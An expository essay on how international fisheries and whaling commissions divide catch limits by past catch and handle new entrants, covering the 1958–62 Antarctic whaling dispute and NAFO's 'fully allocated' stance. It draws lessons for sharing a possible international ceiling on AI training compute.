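# Dividing catch limits by past catch, the dispute over new entrants, and what it predicts for a shared ceiling on AI training compute

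## How a fishing limit is set and divided

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would put a ceiling on it. If one ceiling covered all states together, they would also have to agree on how to divide it. Could a dispute over shares cause the ceiling to fail?

States have divided fish among themselves for decades, but they have never divided computing this way. They divide fish through fisheries commissions (formally, regional fisheries management organisations), the treaty bodies in which states manage a shared stock. The oldest of the tuna commissions dates from 1949. A compute ceiling could lead to the same kind of dispute that these commissions face, between states with a long record of heavy use and latecomers, many of them poorer, who object that dividing by past use rewards the fleets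 that depleted the stock. According to the OECD's *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries*, commissions generally base shares on past catch, and pressure to make room for more countries, above all developing coastal ones, is growing. That paper looked to water and greenhouse gases for lessons about fish. Lessons from one resource apply only partly to another, however. Fish replenish themselves, whereas companies design, build and sell the chips that do the computing.

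### The total and the shares

A commission that limits fishing sets a total allowable catch (TAC), the most that all states together may take from a stock in a year. It also decides the allocation, which is how that total is divided into shares for each state. A state's quota in tonnes is its share multiplied by the TAC.

The commission for southern bluefin tuna separates setting the total from dividing it more cleanly than most. Since 2011 it has used an agreed procedure to set the total for three years at a time, and members share any change in proportion to the percentages they already hold. *Resource allocation in transboundary tuna fisheries* (Seto, Galland and colleagues, 2020) traces those percentages to limits that the three original members placed on their own catches in the 1980s, when catches had fallen by almost two-thirds, and to negotiation since then.

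A limit can apply to fishing capacity and time instead of tonnes caught. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, which covers the eastern Pacific, froze the hold capacity of each national purse-seine fleet at historic levels and imposed closed seasons. Together, these measures roughly divided fishing days among the fleets, but Seto and colleagues note that total purse-seine effort kept rising.

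Scientists advise on the total by estimating how much fishing the stock can bear, but their estimate doesn't determine who should do the fishing. Government delegates decide both the total and how to divide it, usually by consensus. In the Antarctic marine commission, according to *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR*, consensus means the absence of objection rather than unanimity, so a member can let a measure it dislikes pass or block it by objecting.

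Other commissions decide by majority vote. A comparison by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that, with one exception, multilateral fisheries arrangements that take binding decisions this way also have an objection procedure, which lets a member exempt itself from an adopted measure by giving formal notice. Valentin Schatz, of Leuphana University Lüneburg, finds such procedures in the founding treaties of many commissions. A state unhappy with its share can therefore withhold agreement to the total catch limit where consensus is required, or opt out of the limit and keep fishing where a majority decides.

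### Shares from past catch

The usual starting point for an allocation is catch history, a state's recorded past catch from the stock. Negotiators choose a reference period, meaning the years whose catches will count, and then apply a simple formula:

share of a state = its catch in the reference period ÷ the catch of all states in the reference period

Existing users receive shares in proportion to their past use, which economists call grandfathering. The shares add up to one, so a state can gain a larger share only if another accepts a smaller one. A new entrant is a state with little or no catch history that seeks a share of a stock others already fish. Under grandfathering, its share is at or near zero however large the total limit is.

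States can argue over the formula's inputs. Suppose three states, Arden, Brant and Corra, fish one stock. Arden is a distant-water fishing state, which means its fleet works far from home. Brant is a coastal state that built its fleet late and fishes only in its own exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, where it has sovereign rights over the fish. Corra is a developing coastal state whose EEZ holds part of the stock. It has few boats and sells Arden licences to fish in its waters.

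In an early period Arden caught 80,000 tonnes a year, Brant 15,000 and Corra 5,000. In a later period Arden caught 60,000, Brant 48,000 and Corra 12,000. Arden caught 50,000 tonnes a year in Corra's EEZ in the early period and 36,000 in the later one, and caught the rest on the high seas. The three now agree on a total limit of 90,000 tonnes.

They must still agree on a catch attribution rule, which decides whether fish that one state's vessel caught in another state's EEZ count towards the catch history of the vessel's state (the flag state) or the coastal state. With two possible periods and two possible rules, there are four possible allocations.

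| Reference period | Licensed catch counts for | Arden | Brant | Corra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Flag state | 80% (72,000 t) | 15% (13,500 t) | 5% (4,500 t) |
| Late | Flag state | 50% (45,000 t) | 40% (36,000 t) | 10% (9,000 t) |
| Early | Coastal state | 30% (27,000 t) | 15% (13,500 t) | 55% (49,500 t) |
| Late | Coastal state | 20% (18,000 t) | 40% (36,000 t) | 40% (36,000 t) |

Under the flag rule, moving from the early period to the late one cuts Arden's quota by 27,000 tonnes a year and more than doubles Brant's. Keeping the late period but switching to the coastal rule cuts Arden's quota by another 27,000 tonnes and quadruples Corra's. Corra's largest quota in the table is eleven times its smallest, although all the quotas are based on the same catch records.

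The two choices also interact. Brant has no stake in the attribution rule, because its boats fish only in its own waters. Corra prefers the late period under the flag rule and the early period under the coastal rule, so it cannot know which years to argue for until the attribution rule is settled. The dispute over shares can also raise the total. If the three states adopt the second row and Corra then insists on 18,000 tonnes instead of its 9,000, Arden and Brant can give up 9,000 tonnes between them, or all three can agree to a total of 99,000 tonnes, a tenth above their own limit.

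Real fleets differ as much as the invented ones. *Who Gets the Catch?* (Davis, Hanich and colleagues, 2022) compares the catch each fleet reported to the western and central Pacific tuna commission with its catch in its own national waters. Japan's reported catch was 8 times its catch in home waters, the United States' was 22 times and Taiwan's was 29 times. The fleets of Nauru, Palau, Tuvalu and several other island states caught at most a fifth as much as all vessels caught in those states' waters. Indonesia, the Philippines, Vietnam and Australia are in Brant's position, since their catch in the region comes from domestic fleets in their own national waters.

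Official statistics normally attribute a catch to the country whose flag the vessel flies. Davis and colleagues trace this convention to 1954, 28 years before the treaty that established EEZs worldwide. The UN Statistical Commission was dealing with a question about trade figures, and thought that attribution by flag would "usually produce useful figures". The statisticians who maintain the convention say that changing it would break the continuity of the data. That is a reasonable argument for keeping it in a statistical series but a weak one for using it to distribute fishing rights, and members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission have long disagreed over whether to keep using it for that purpose.

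In an earlier version of *Fact or fiction?* (Haas, Goodman and colleagues, 2024), which aims to clarify the legal terms that negotiators use, Haas and colleagues also point out that dividing limits by catch history can reward states for having subsidised their fleets, and that it disadvantages developing states that hope to fish their own waters but have not yet done so. The great advantage of using catch history is that it is easy to apply. A catch record is a single number, while fairness to poorer states could mean several things, and Seto and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the alternatives have made less headway.

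### What the law requires

Two treaties set the rules for the bargaining. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) gives each coastal state sovereign rights to exploit, conserve and manage the natural resources in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ). All states, including landlocked ones, are free to fish on the high seas beyond the EEZs. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 96% of the world's marine catch between 2009 and 2014 came from EEZs.

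Freedom of fishing is subject to a state's other treaty obligations, the rights and interests of coastal states, and duties of conservation. The UN Secretariat's *Background Paper* (1993) for the talks on a second treaty added that the duty of "due regard" for other states implies at least that each state's right to fish must be limited in proportion to the rights of the others. The paper gave no formula for this limit.

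A record of past catch does not by itself create a legal right. International law does recognise a "historic fishing right", but Haas and colleagues explain that this differs from catch history. It generally requires at least a century of continuous fishing and recognition by other states. It mostly concerns local communities fishing in a neighbour's waters, and it cannot arise on the high seas. Distant-water fleets that invoke their past catch are therefore relying more on the practice of commissions than on a right of their own.

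The second treaty is the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), which covers stocks that straddle the edge of an EEZ or migrate over long distances. *The principles of allocation systems and criteria for Indian Ocean Tuna fisheries* (Mfodwo and Noye, 2011) reports that fewer than half of the parties to the 1982 Convention had ratified the agreement in 2011, but still describes it as the guiding framework.

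Under Article 8, only states that join the relevant commission, or agree to apply its rules, may have access to the fish. States with a "real interest" in the fishery may join, and the terms of membership may not discriminate against them. The treaty does not define "real interest". Haas and colleagues report one legal reading that includes even states that have never fished the stock but would like to. They also cite a warning that a state turned away by a commission may start fishing outside the rules to show that it has an interest.

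Membership brings a seat, but no particular quantity of fish. Article 10(b) requires members to agree, "as appropriate", on participatory rights such as allocations of catch or fishing effort, and Article 10(i) requires them to agree on how to accommodate the interests of new members. Article 11 then lists what they must take into account when they decide the rights of a new member:

- the status of the stocks and the existing level of fishing effort
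- the interests, fishing patterns and practices of new and existing members
- their contributions to conservation, data collection and research
- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on the stocks
- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on marine life
- the interests of developing states in the region in whose waters the stocks also occur

The list is open-ended, since it begins with "inter alia" (among other things), and its items have no assigned weights. If Corra applied to join a commission that Arden had founded, Arden could cite the level of existing effort and its own fishing patterns, and Corra could cite the last item. Both would be applying Article 11 correctly, and the result could be a share of 5% or 40%. The article also covers only new members, so it provides no rule for dividing the catch among the founders.

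Articles 24 and 25 strengthen the position of developing states but give no number. Article 24 requires states to consider the vulnerability of developing countries that depend on fish, to protect access for small-scale and indigenous fishers, and to avoid shifting a "disproportionate burden" of conservation onto developing states. The treaty has no test for when a burden is disproportionate. Article 25 calls for helping developing states enter high-seas fisheries, including by easing access, but makes that access subject to Article 11, which lists factors without weighting them.

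A commission has a legal benchmark for its members' total catch, but none for each member's share. Article 5 directs states to use the best scientific evidence and to keep stocks at, or restore them to, levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield, subject to economic and environmental qualifications. Article 6 bars them from using a lack of information as a reason to delay.

### Rival bases for a share

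Negotiators have filled the gap with several competing principles. Catch history gives the largest shares to the states that have caught the most. Zonal attachment divides a stock by how much of it lives in each state's EEZ, regardless of who has been catching it. Equal shares are based on the idea that every state has the same freedom of the high seas; in the invented case, each would get 30,000 tonnes. Need favours people who rely on the fish for food or make a living from small-scale fishing. Dependence is measured by how much of a state's economy relies on the fishery, so it can favour a rich fishing nation as well as a poor one. A compliance record raises or lowers a state's share according to how well it has followed the commission's rules.

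A commission can combine these. The guide by Mfodwo and Noye describes a sequence in which members fix the total, calculate a baseline share for each state, adjust the baselines with correction factors and then redistribute quota to reach a final allocation. When they wrote, no commission had a permanent system of this kind. Nine years later, Seto and colleagues compared all five tuna commissions and found that four had adopted principles for allocation. All four named catch history and endorsed some form of equity, but none had a system for turning its principles into shares. Members still bargained directly, and the results stayed close to past catch. The concerns of developing states were mostly addressed through exemptions from the limits rather than dedicated shares.

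An exemption is often easier to grant than a share, because no other member has to give up quota for it. But the total catch then stays within the limit only if the exempt states happen to catch little. According to a presentation to the Australian Marine Sciences Association (2026), opt-outs and exemptions that stem from equity concerns already undermine the effectiveness of the tuna commissions of the Indian Ocean and the western and central Pacific, both of which have a legal duty to follow the science.

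## Antarctic whaling: the fight over national shares, 1958–1962

Around 1960, five industrial states (Norway, Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the Soviet Union) fought over how to divide a single Antarctic whale catch limit set by the International Whaling Commission (IWC). No developing coastal state took part, and nobody disputed which country a catch belonged to. The countries with older fleets had to decide how much of the limit to leave for the Soviet fleet, which was about to grow from one factory ship to four.

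### One total and no national quotas

Fifteen states signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946. Under it, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) set a single Antarctic catch limit for all factory ships. These ships processed whales at sea, while smaller boats called catchers hunted them. Article V of the convention barred the commission from dividing the limit among countries. According to the whale biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham, in their history of Soviet whaling, *Too Much Is Never Enough*, the drafters wanted to stop the established whaling countries from monopolising the whales. A new country with ships could therefore start whaling without first obtaining a share of the limit.

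The commission counted the total in blue whale units, a measure introduced in 1931 to limit the output of whale oil. One blue whale was taken to yield as much oil as 2 fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or 6 sei whales:

catch in units = blue + (fin ÷ 2) + (humpback ÷ 2.5) + (sei ÷ 6)

In the 1958–59 season the fleets caught 1,191 blue whales, 25,837 fin whales, 2,394 humpbacks and 1,402 sei whales, or 15,300.8 units. A limit in units did not protect any particular species. Apart from minimum sizes and shorter seasons for blue whales and humpbacks, a fleet could fill the limit with whatever whales it found. The yearly catch of blue whales fell from 6,862 in 1947–48 to 1,191 in 1958–59, while the limit fell only from 16,000 units to 15,000.

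All hunting stopped when the fleets' combined catch reached the total. The expeditions telegraphed their catches to a committee in Norway every week, and every day once the total was near. On 11 March 1959 the count was 14,307 units, and the next day the committee told all expeditions to stop at midnight on 16 March. A company that left a whale alone could lose it to another before the closing date, so companies bought more and faster boats. The Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics XLIV* (1960) lists 129 catcher boats in 1946–47 and 257 in 1955–56, with engines more than 50% more powerful. Over the same years the season shrank from 121 days to 58, while whale oil output hardly changed, at 1.73 million barrels in the first season and 1.80 million in the last. Members of the commission called the race "the Whaling Olympics". National quotas offered a way to end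 it, because a company with a guaranteed share could catch that share with fewer boats.

### The talks outside the commission

Under Article V, the five governments had to negotiate shares outside the IWC, and they began in 1958. Norway had the strongest claim from catch history. In 1958–59 it ran 9 of the 20 factory ships and took about 5,800 units, or 38% of the catch. Japan took about 5,000 with 6 ships. The Soviet Union had only one factory ship and 24 of the 235 catchers, but it surprised the others by announcing a large expansion. It was then offered 20% of the total if it added no more than three fleets in seven years, and it accepted. The Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad (1962), dates the Soviet pledge to November 1958. The 20% share was about twice the Soviet share of the catchers then operating, and it was based on ships that were not yet in service.

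That was the easiest part of the deal, as Ivashchenko and Clapham note. The other four states needed more than three years to divide the remaining 80%. When the first talks failed, Norway and the Netherlands left the convention on 1 July 1959. (Ivashchenko and Clapham say that Japan left too, but the whaling statistics record only two withdrawals.)

National declarations then largely replaced the common limit, according to the committee's next account, *International Whaling Statistics XLVI* (1961). Norway proposed that each of the four states limit its catch to what it had taken in 1958–59, which would have divided the whales by catch history using a single season as the reference period. Norway set itself 5,800 units, the Japanese companies agreed to about 5,000, and the British limit was 2,500. The Dutch government replied that it had no authority to restrict its fleet, though the one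 Dutch company promised not to exceed 1,200. These figures add up to 14,500, and the Soviet Union had claimed another 3,000. The IWC's total of 15,000 still applied to the remaining members. Nobody had proposed changing it at the 1959 meeting, according to *International Whaling Commission*, a summary of the commission's report.

In 1960 the commission suspended the Antarctic total for two seasons to make it easier for Norway and the Netherlands to return, according to *International Whaling Statistics XLVIII* (1962). It asked each state to stay within its 1959–60 limit. Norway rejoined on 23 September 1960, but the Netherlands refused to return without an agreement on national quotas. The limits that the five states declared for 1960–61 came to 17,780 units, almost a fifth more than the suspended total. Japan and the Soviet Union objected to the suspension, so the old total of 15,000 units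 formally still bound them. The five fleets caught 16,434 units, more than in any other season between 1947–48 and 1964–65. The declared limits for 1961–62 again came to 17,780 units (*International Whaling Statistics L*, 1963), though Norway's was 700 units lower and Japan's 700 higher after the sale of a Norwegian ship.

Norway gave notice of a second withdrawal on 29 December 1961. The Netherlands rejoined on 4 May 1962. On 6 June the five states signed an agreement in London on shares, and Norway cancelled its notice the same day. The first column of figures below shows the percentages they agreed on, and the others show how these changed as ships were sold.

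| State | Agreed June 1962 | 1962–63 | 1963–64 | 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 33% | 41% | 46% | 52% |
| Norway | 32% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Soviet Union | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0% |

The agreement (UK Treaty Series, 1963) barred the five countries from adding factory ships except by buying them from one another, though it allowed one more Soviet ship. Quota could change hands only when a factory ship was sold (*International Whaling Statistics LII*, 1964). Japan bought ships from British, Norwegian and Dutch companies, mainly for the quota that came with them, so the British and the Dutch were paid to leave Antarctic whaling. Norway, which had taken 38% of the catch in 1958–59, ended up with 28% of the quota.

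The Soviet Union exceeded its 20% share. In 1962–63 it reported 2,816 units, but according to records opened after the Cold War it caught 4,353, almost 34% of the true total for all fleets.

### Advice, totals and catches

Warnings that the total catch limit was too high came years before the talks on national shares. In 1951 the commission's chairman said that 16,000 units was "on the high side", according to *Whaling In Antarctic* (1951) in New Zealand's The Press. In 1954 the commission's scientific subcommittee recommended 14,500, but the commission kept the limit at 15,500. The limit fell to 14,500 in 1956–57, but by 1958 the scientists were suggesting 10,000.

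Dutch scientists, notably E. J. Slijper, rejected every assessment that showed a decline, and in 1958 the Dutch commissioner proposed raising the total to 16,000. The commission voted for 14,500 instead. The Netherlands lodged an objection, the other four whaling states then did the same, and the limit for those four returned to 15,000.

The table sets the scientists' position beside the total and the reported catch of the factory-ship fleets, both in blue whale units.

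| Season | Scientists' position | Total | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | 10,000 suggested | 15,000 | 15,301 |
| 1959–60 | Majority see a decline and want "drastic restrictions" | 15,000, for members only | 15,512 |
| 1960–61 | Independent review under way | Suspended | 16,434 |
| 1961–62 | Review continues | Suspended | 15,253 |
| 1962–63 | Review continues | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963–64 | Review reports to the commission | 10,000 | 8,429 |
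| 1964–65 | Further cuts recommended | 8,000, set by the whaling states | 6,986 |

The total catch limit did not fall to the 10,000 units suggested in 1958 until the 1963–64 season, five seasons later. (Ivashchenko and Clapham give 9,000 for that season, but a later amendment reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission confirms 10,000.) By then the fleets could not catch that many. In 1962–63, Norway took only a third of its quota of 4,200 units, and the five fleets together caught a quarter less than the total limit.

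The whalers kept their catches up by turning to smaller whales. In 1964–65 they took 20 blue whales and 19,874 sei whales, according to *International Whaling Statistics LVI* (1965). The sei catch was about a third of the Antarctic stock, and *New Whaling Agreements*, an article in the conservation journal *Oryx*, put that season's catches at more than twice what the stocks could stand. For 1965–66 the scientists advised a total of at most 2,500 units. The commission adopted 4,500 and promised to bring the total below the stocks' combined sustainable yield by 1967–68. It set 3,200 for that season and the next, which *International Whaling Statistics LXIV* (1969) describes as in line with the promise. Counting from 1958–59, nine seasons passed before the commission adopted a total that it intended to be sustainable.

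### Did the dispute over shares delay the cut?

The dispute over shares led directly to the suspension of the total catch limit for two seasons, because the commission was trying to win back states that had left over shares. Ivashchenko and Clapham argue that the failure to agree on shares caused the withdrawals, that the withdrawals made it impossible to agree on a limit, and that the voluntary limits that replaced it let catches rise above the old total. The timing also fits, since the shares agreement came into force in April 1963 and the commission cut the total by a third that summer.

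However, only a fairly small part of the extra catch can be traced to the missing limit. The fleets reported catching 47,198 units in the three seasons from 1959–60 to 1961–62. A limit of 15,000 a season would have allowed 45,000, and the 10,000 that scientists had suggested would have allowed 30,000. The breakdown of the common limit therefore accounts for about 2,200 of the 17,200 units caught beyond the scientists' advice. The dispute caused the rest only if the commission would otherwise have followed that advice, which is doubtful given its record before 1958.

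The commission's record after 1962 points the same way. Shares were settled until the end of the 1965–66 season, yet the whaling states went on refusing cuts. John Gulland, one of four scientists who carried out the independent review, reported that the four states still whaling rejected its recommendations, and in *Plight of the Whales* he was by then looking for another way to save the industry from itself. When the commission voted in 1964 to protect blue whales throughout the Antarctic, all five parties to the shares agreement objected, although their fleets had caught only 112 in the previous season. But in 1965 the commission made the largest proportional cut of the period during an open quarrel over shares. It agreed on 4,500 units in May, and in July it approved that total without agreeing on how to split it, as The Press' *Antarctic Whaling* (1965) reported.

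J. N. Tønnessen and A. O. Johnsen, who wrote the standard history of modern whaling, attribute the commission's failure to a conflict between conserving whales and the industry's economic interests. Michael Heazle, who studied the use of science at the IWC, emphasises scientific uncertainty, which the Dutch first used to resist lower limits and other delegations took up later. Both explanations apply to the years before and after the talks on shares. They also make it harder to credit the shares agreement with the cut of 1963. *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64* (1964) records that the independent review, begun in 1960, came before the commission in July 1963. The catch had just fallen by a quarter. The dispute over shares, scientific uncertainty and the industry's economic interests had all become weaker obstacles to a cut within about a year, so we cannot tell from the timing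 which of them mattered most.

On this evidence, the dispute over shares probably made the delay worse between 1959 and 1962, but investment and disputed science would have caused a long delay without it. But the investment was partly a result of the bargaining. The Soviet Union won its 20% share by announcing new ships, and put three new factory ships into service between 1959 and 1961. Japan increased its share by buying other countries' fleets, and each purchase gave it more to lose from a lower total.

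The dispute also delayed inspection. Norway first proposed placing international observers on factory ships in 1954, but the scheme began only in 1972. The Soviet Union would not discuss it until every Antarctic whaling state had joined the convention, then until all five had ratified the shares agreement, and later until the others had revised the shares in its favour. A secret Soviet report from 1961 suggests another motive. It estimated that 60% of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic had been taken in breach of the rules, and that observers would end those catches. Ivashchenko and Clapham think the Soviet Union more likely demanded a larger share to keep observers off its ships than because it seriously wanted more whales.

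## The Northwest Atlantic: an early catch-history formula and the refusal of new members

The five whaling states divided the Antarctic catch by bargaining. About a decade later, states fishing in the Northwest Atlantic began dividing theirs by formula. They belonged to the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries (ICNAF), whose convention came into force in 1950 and covered the waters off Greenland, eastern Canada and New England. Coastal states overturned many of these shares in 1977 by extending their fishing zones to 200 miles. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which replaced ICNAF, kept the remaining shares and later warned new members to expect very little.

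### The 40-40-10-10 formula

ICNAF had five member governments at its first meeting in 1951 and 18 by 1975. Kulka, in *History and Description of the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries*, describes an "overwhelming expansion" of long-distance fleets in the 1950s and 1960s, with lasting effects on the fish. Under the original convention, the members could close areas and seasons, set size limits for fish, ban types of gear and fix an overall catch limit for a species. The convention did not provide for dividing that limit among countries, so every fleet had the same reason to race as the whalers. The neighbouring commission in the Northeast Atlantic had even less power. According to Halliday and Pinhorn, in *North Atlantic Fishery Management Systems*, it could neither limit total catches nor divide them until 1974, because every member government had to approve the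 change. In the meantime its members agreed on catches outside the commission, as the whaling states had done.

Bailey, Ishimura and colleagues, in *Present and future allocation approaches for internationally shared fish stocks*, date ICNAF's first national limits to between 1969 and 1972. The reference list in NAFO's *History of the Northwest Atlantic Fishery* (2012) includes Canadian and American notes on quota allocation procedures from 1971, which fits those dates. The formula divided each total allowable catch into four parts:

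- 40% in proportion to each state's average catch over ten years
- 40% in proportion to each state's average catch over three years
- 10% for coastal states
- 10% for special needs

Catch history therefore determined how four-fifths of every limit was divided. A newcomer with no coast in the region could get a share only from the last tenth.

The three invented states from the first section can illustrate the formula. Suppose their early-period catches are their ten-year averages and their late-period catches are their three-year averages. The total is again 90,000 tonnes, each catch counts for the flag state, and the two coastal states, Brant and Corra, split the coastal tenth equally.

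| Part of the total | Tonnes | Arden | Brant | Corra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average (40%) | 36,000 | 28,800 | 5,400 | 1,800 |
| Three-year average (40%) | 36,000 | 18,000 | 14,400 | 3,600 |
| Coastal states (10%) | 9,000 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Special needs (10%) | 9,000 | – | – | – |
| Quota | 90,000 | 46,800 | 24,300 | 9,900 |

Arden, the distant-water state, gets 52% of the total, Brant 27% and Corra 11%, with a tenth held back. The coastal tenth raises Corra's allocation slightly above the 9,000 tonnes it would get from its recent catch alone, but the coastal attribution rule would raise it far more.

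The formula also gives recent years far more weight than it seems to. If both averages end in the same year and the total catch is steady, each of the last three years determines how about 17% of the limit is divided, and each of the seven years before them determines 4%. A fleet that expects quotas can therefore gain by fishing hard just before they begin, while a state that stops fishing to let a stock recover loses part of its claim. The legal scholar Andrew Serdy, in *Postmodern International Fisheries Law, or We Are All Coastal States Now* (2011), warns against discouraging states from stopping voluntarily by letting those that carry on use their later catches to their own advantage.

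### What the 200-mile zones changed

By 1977 ICNAF had divided the limits for some 70 stocks. Then Canada and the United States took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles. ICNAF's area had begun at the edge of their narrower territorial waters, so a large part of it now lay inside national zones. Under the formula, the coastal states had a claim to a tenth of each limit plus a share based on their own past catch. Inside their zones they now controlled the whole limit, and the European and Soviet fleets were no longer guaranteed a share based on their past catch.

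Halliday and Pinhorn conclude that the new zones made ICNAF's convention unsuitable. Governments agreed on a replacement in Ottawa in 1978, and it took effect on 1 January 1979. ICNAF had 12 members when it dissolved at the end of that year. Six others, including the United States, had already left.

Many foreign fleets moved to the "nose and tail" of the Grand Banks, the parts of that fishing ground beyond Canada's zone. NAFO managed the fishing there and took over ICNAF's system for sharing quotas. The shares therefore survived only where no coastal state had gained control of access. Bailey and colleagues report that even there, several European countries often exceeded the limits, and that NAFO's members lodged about ten objections a year in the 1980s and 1990s, often setting their own quotas afterwards.

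### "Fully allocated"

The United States joined NAFO in 1995. Other members already held the shares, and the United States received almost no quota, even though it had a coast on the Northwest Atlantic and New Englanders had fished there since the 1600s. A member without its own share of a stock could use a small common quota, labelled "Others" in NAFO's allocation table. In a shrimp fishery that NAFO limited by fishing days, an allowance of 100 days served the same purpose.

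Korea was worse off as a member than it had been outside. Its delegate told the 1999 annual meeting that Korea had fished up to 9,000 tonnes before joining and that its quota was now too small to support any fishery, according to NAFO's *Report of the General Council* (1999). Ukraine joined two weeks before the same meeting. Its crews had worked in the area for years, first in the Soviet fleet and then under the flags of NAFO members. Under the usual rule, which attributes catch to the flag state, the fish they caught counted toward other countries' catch histories.

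At that meeting the members agreed by consensus on NAFO's *Resolution to Guide the Expectations of Future New Members* (1999). It confirms that any state may join, but warns new members that the stocks are fully allocated "presently and for the foreseeable future", and that they can probably fish only under the "Others" quota or for stocks that don't yet have catch limits.

The United States, a recent arrival with little quota, had drafted the text. A year earlier it had proposed giving coastal states priority, which would have helped its claim, but Japan replied that no international agreement provided for such a preference. At a meeting in Halifax in April 1999, the Americans turned to the claims of states that had not yet joined. Their first paper, printed in NAFO's *Report of the Working Group on Allocation of Fishing Rights* (1999), left open the possibility of sharing the catch more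 broadly once stocks recovered, but the resolution doesn't mention recovery. Several members had answered that the benefits of recovery should go only to current members, who had restrained themselves and contributed to conservation.

The American paper based its case on Article 11 of the Fish Stocks Agreement, an open-ended list of factors for deciding a new member's rights. It argued that newcomers could not make "strong claims" because of the poor state of the stocks, the existing level of fishing and their own lack of contributions to research and conservation. The paper also noted that every relevant coastal state and every state with a significant fishing history in the area had already joined NAFO. The refusal therefore mainly affected states that had never fished there or had fished outside NAFO's rules. This makes it easier to defend than it would be in a region where many developing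 coastal states were still waiting for a share.

Denmark, speaking for the Faroe Islands and Greenland, proposed a more generous system. When a closed fishery reopened, 90% of the total would go to the previous quota holders and 10% to "Others". If the total rose above its highest level of the 1980s, a third of the increase would go to existing holders, a third to members whose economies depended overwhelmingly on the sea, and a third to "Others". New members would compete on equal terms for fisheries that had no limits yet. The chairman added these ideas to a "shopping list" of criteria without weighting them. In 2012 Bailey and colleagues wrote that the working group had struggled to agree on a full set of criteria.

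Stocks could be "fully allocated" without being fully fished. Only four of NAFO's total catch limits were above zero in 1999, because most of the stocks were closed to fishing. Japan complained that some members used hardly any of their large quotas while others could have caught more, and Korea asked NAFO to reallocate the unused quota. The members made no room for newcomers even when a limit rose. NAFO raised the total for Greenland halibut from 27,000 to 33,000 tonnes for 2000, but under its system each holder's quota rises with the total.

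The United States has since made small gains. It received quotas for three stocks for 2025, along with access to "Others", according to *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States*, a government notice to American vessels that lists eleven principal species or groups managed by NAFO. Korea delayed joining the southern bluefin tuna commission until it had negotiated a quota, and Serdy suggests that its "bruising experience" in NAFO may have been the reason.

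### The new member problem

NAFO's members wanted to keep the benefits of recovery for themselves. Economists explain this with an argument they call the new member problem. Veijo Kaitala and Gordon Munro developed it in the 1990s, when states were negotiating and signing the Fish Stocks Agreement, and Pedro Pintassilgo and Clara Costa Duarte later analysed it further.

Suppose two states share a fish stock. If both restrain themselves, the stock recovers and each earns 60. If both overfish, each earns 45. Restraint is better as long as they are alone. But a third state sees the recovered stock, joins the commission and receives an equal share. The total of 120 is now split three ways, so each founder earns 40, less than the 45 from overfishing. If the founders expect this from the start, they have no reason to restrain themselves.

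The newcomer does not have to be certain to arrive. If the chance of entry is *p*, each founder can expect this from restraint:

60 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 60 − 20*p*

This falls below 45 once *p* is above 75%. The calculation assumes that only a healthy stock attracts a newcomer. If the third state would also join an overfished fishery, the founders would earn 30 each by overfishing (90 divided by three) and 40 by restraint, so restraint would again be the better choice. Ukraine joined NAFO when most stocks were closed, so newcomers do not always wait for a recovery, though they may join because they expect one.

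In the example, the founders need at least 45 each, so they can offer the newcomer at most 30, or a quarter of the total instead of a third. The newcomer will accept only if it gets at least what it could earn by fishing outside the agreement. If that is 20, any share between 20 and 30 satisfies all three states, but if it is 35, no division does. Bailey and colleagues describe an early model of the Baltic Sea fishery with this problem. The states' combined earnings from acting alone were higher than those from full cooperation, so no way of sharing the catch could have kept them all cooperating. Later research on the same fishery found a sharing rule that satisfied every state, but only if cooperation increased the total benefits enough.

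### The proposed cures and what they cost

Closed membership protects the founders' 60 each only if outsiders also stay off the fishing grounds. Vessels from Panama, Chile and Mexico fished NAFO's stocks without belonging to it. The problem had shrunk by the late 1990s. NAFO's members sighted four non-member vessels in 1998 and two in 1999, and thought their new enforcement scheme might explain the fall. But non-member vessels were also moving to the Northeast Atlantic, so at least some of the fishing had gone elsewhere. These vessels often changed their registration between Belize, Honduras and São Tomé and Príncipe. The Antarctic marine commission also keeps out new members, though less openly. The OECD paper describes a "catch 22" in its rules, under which a state must be doing research or fishing in the area to become a member, while only members may fish.

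A commission can instead set quota aside for newcomers or cut every existing share when one arrives. In the example, a reserve of 10% costs the founders little, since they still earn 54 each, but it offers the newcomer only 12. A state that could earn 20 outside would turn that down. A reserve of 30 might bring that state in, but it leaves the founders no better off than if they had overfished. The OECD paper warns that both methods can lead states to decide they would do better without the agreement.

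Some commissions have avoided cutting anyone's quota by adding the newcomer's share to the total catch limit. When Korea and Taiwan joined the southern bluefin tuna commission in 2001 and 2002, existing members kept their previous quotas. Unless the stock could sustain more than the old total, raising the limit this way reduces everyone's later catches.

**A waiting period** gives the founders time to profit from their restraint. In the example, overfishing earns each founder 45 a year, or 900 over 20 years. Restraint earns each founder 60 a year while the newcomer waits and 40 a year afterwards, so it earns more over the 20 years if the wait is longer than five years. This calculation ignores the years the stock needs to recover and the greater value governments place on early income. The newcomer bears the cost, and may prefer to fish outside the agreement until its turn comes. The Fish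 Stocks Agreement contains no waiting period, and Serdy thinks the more likely reason is governments' "need for instant gratification".

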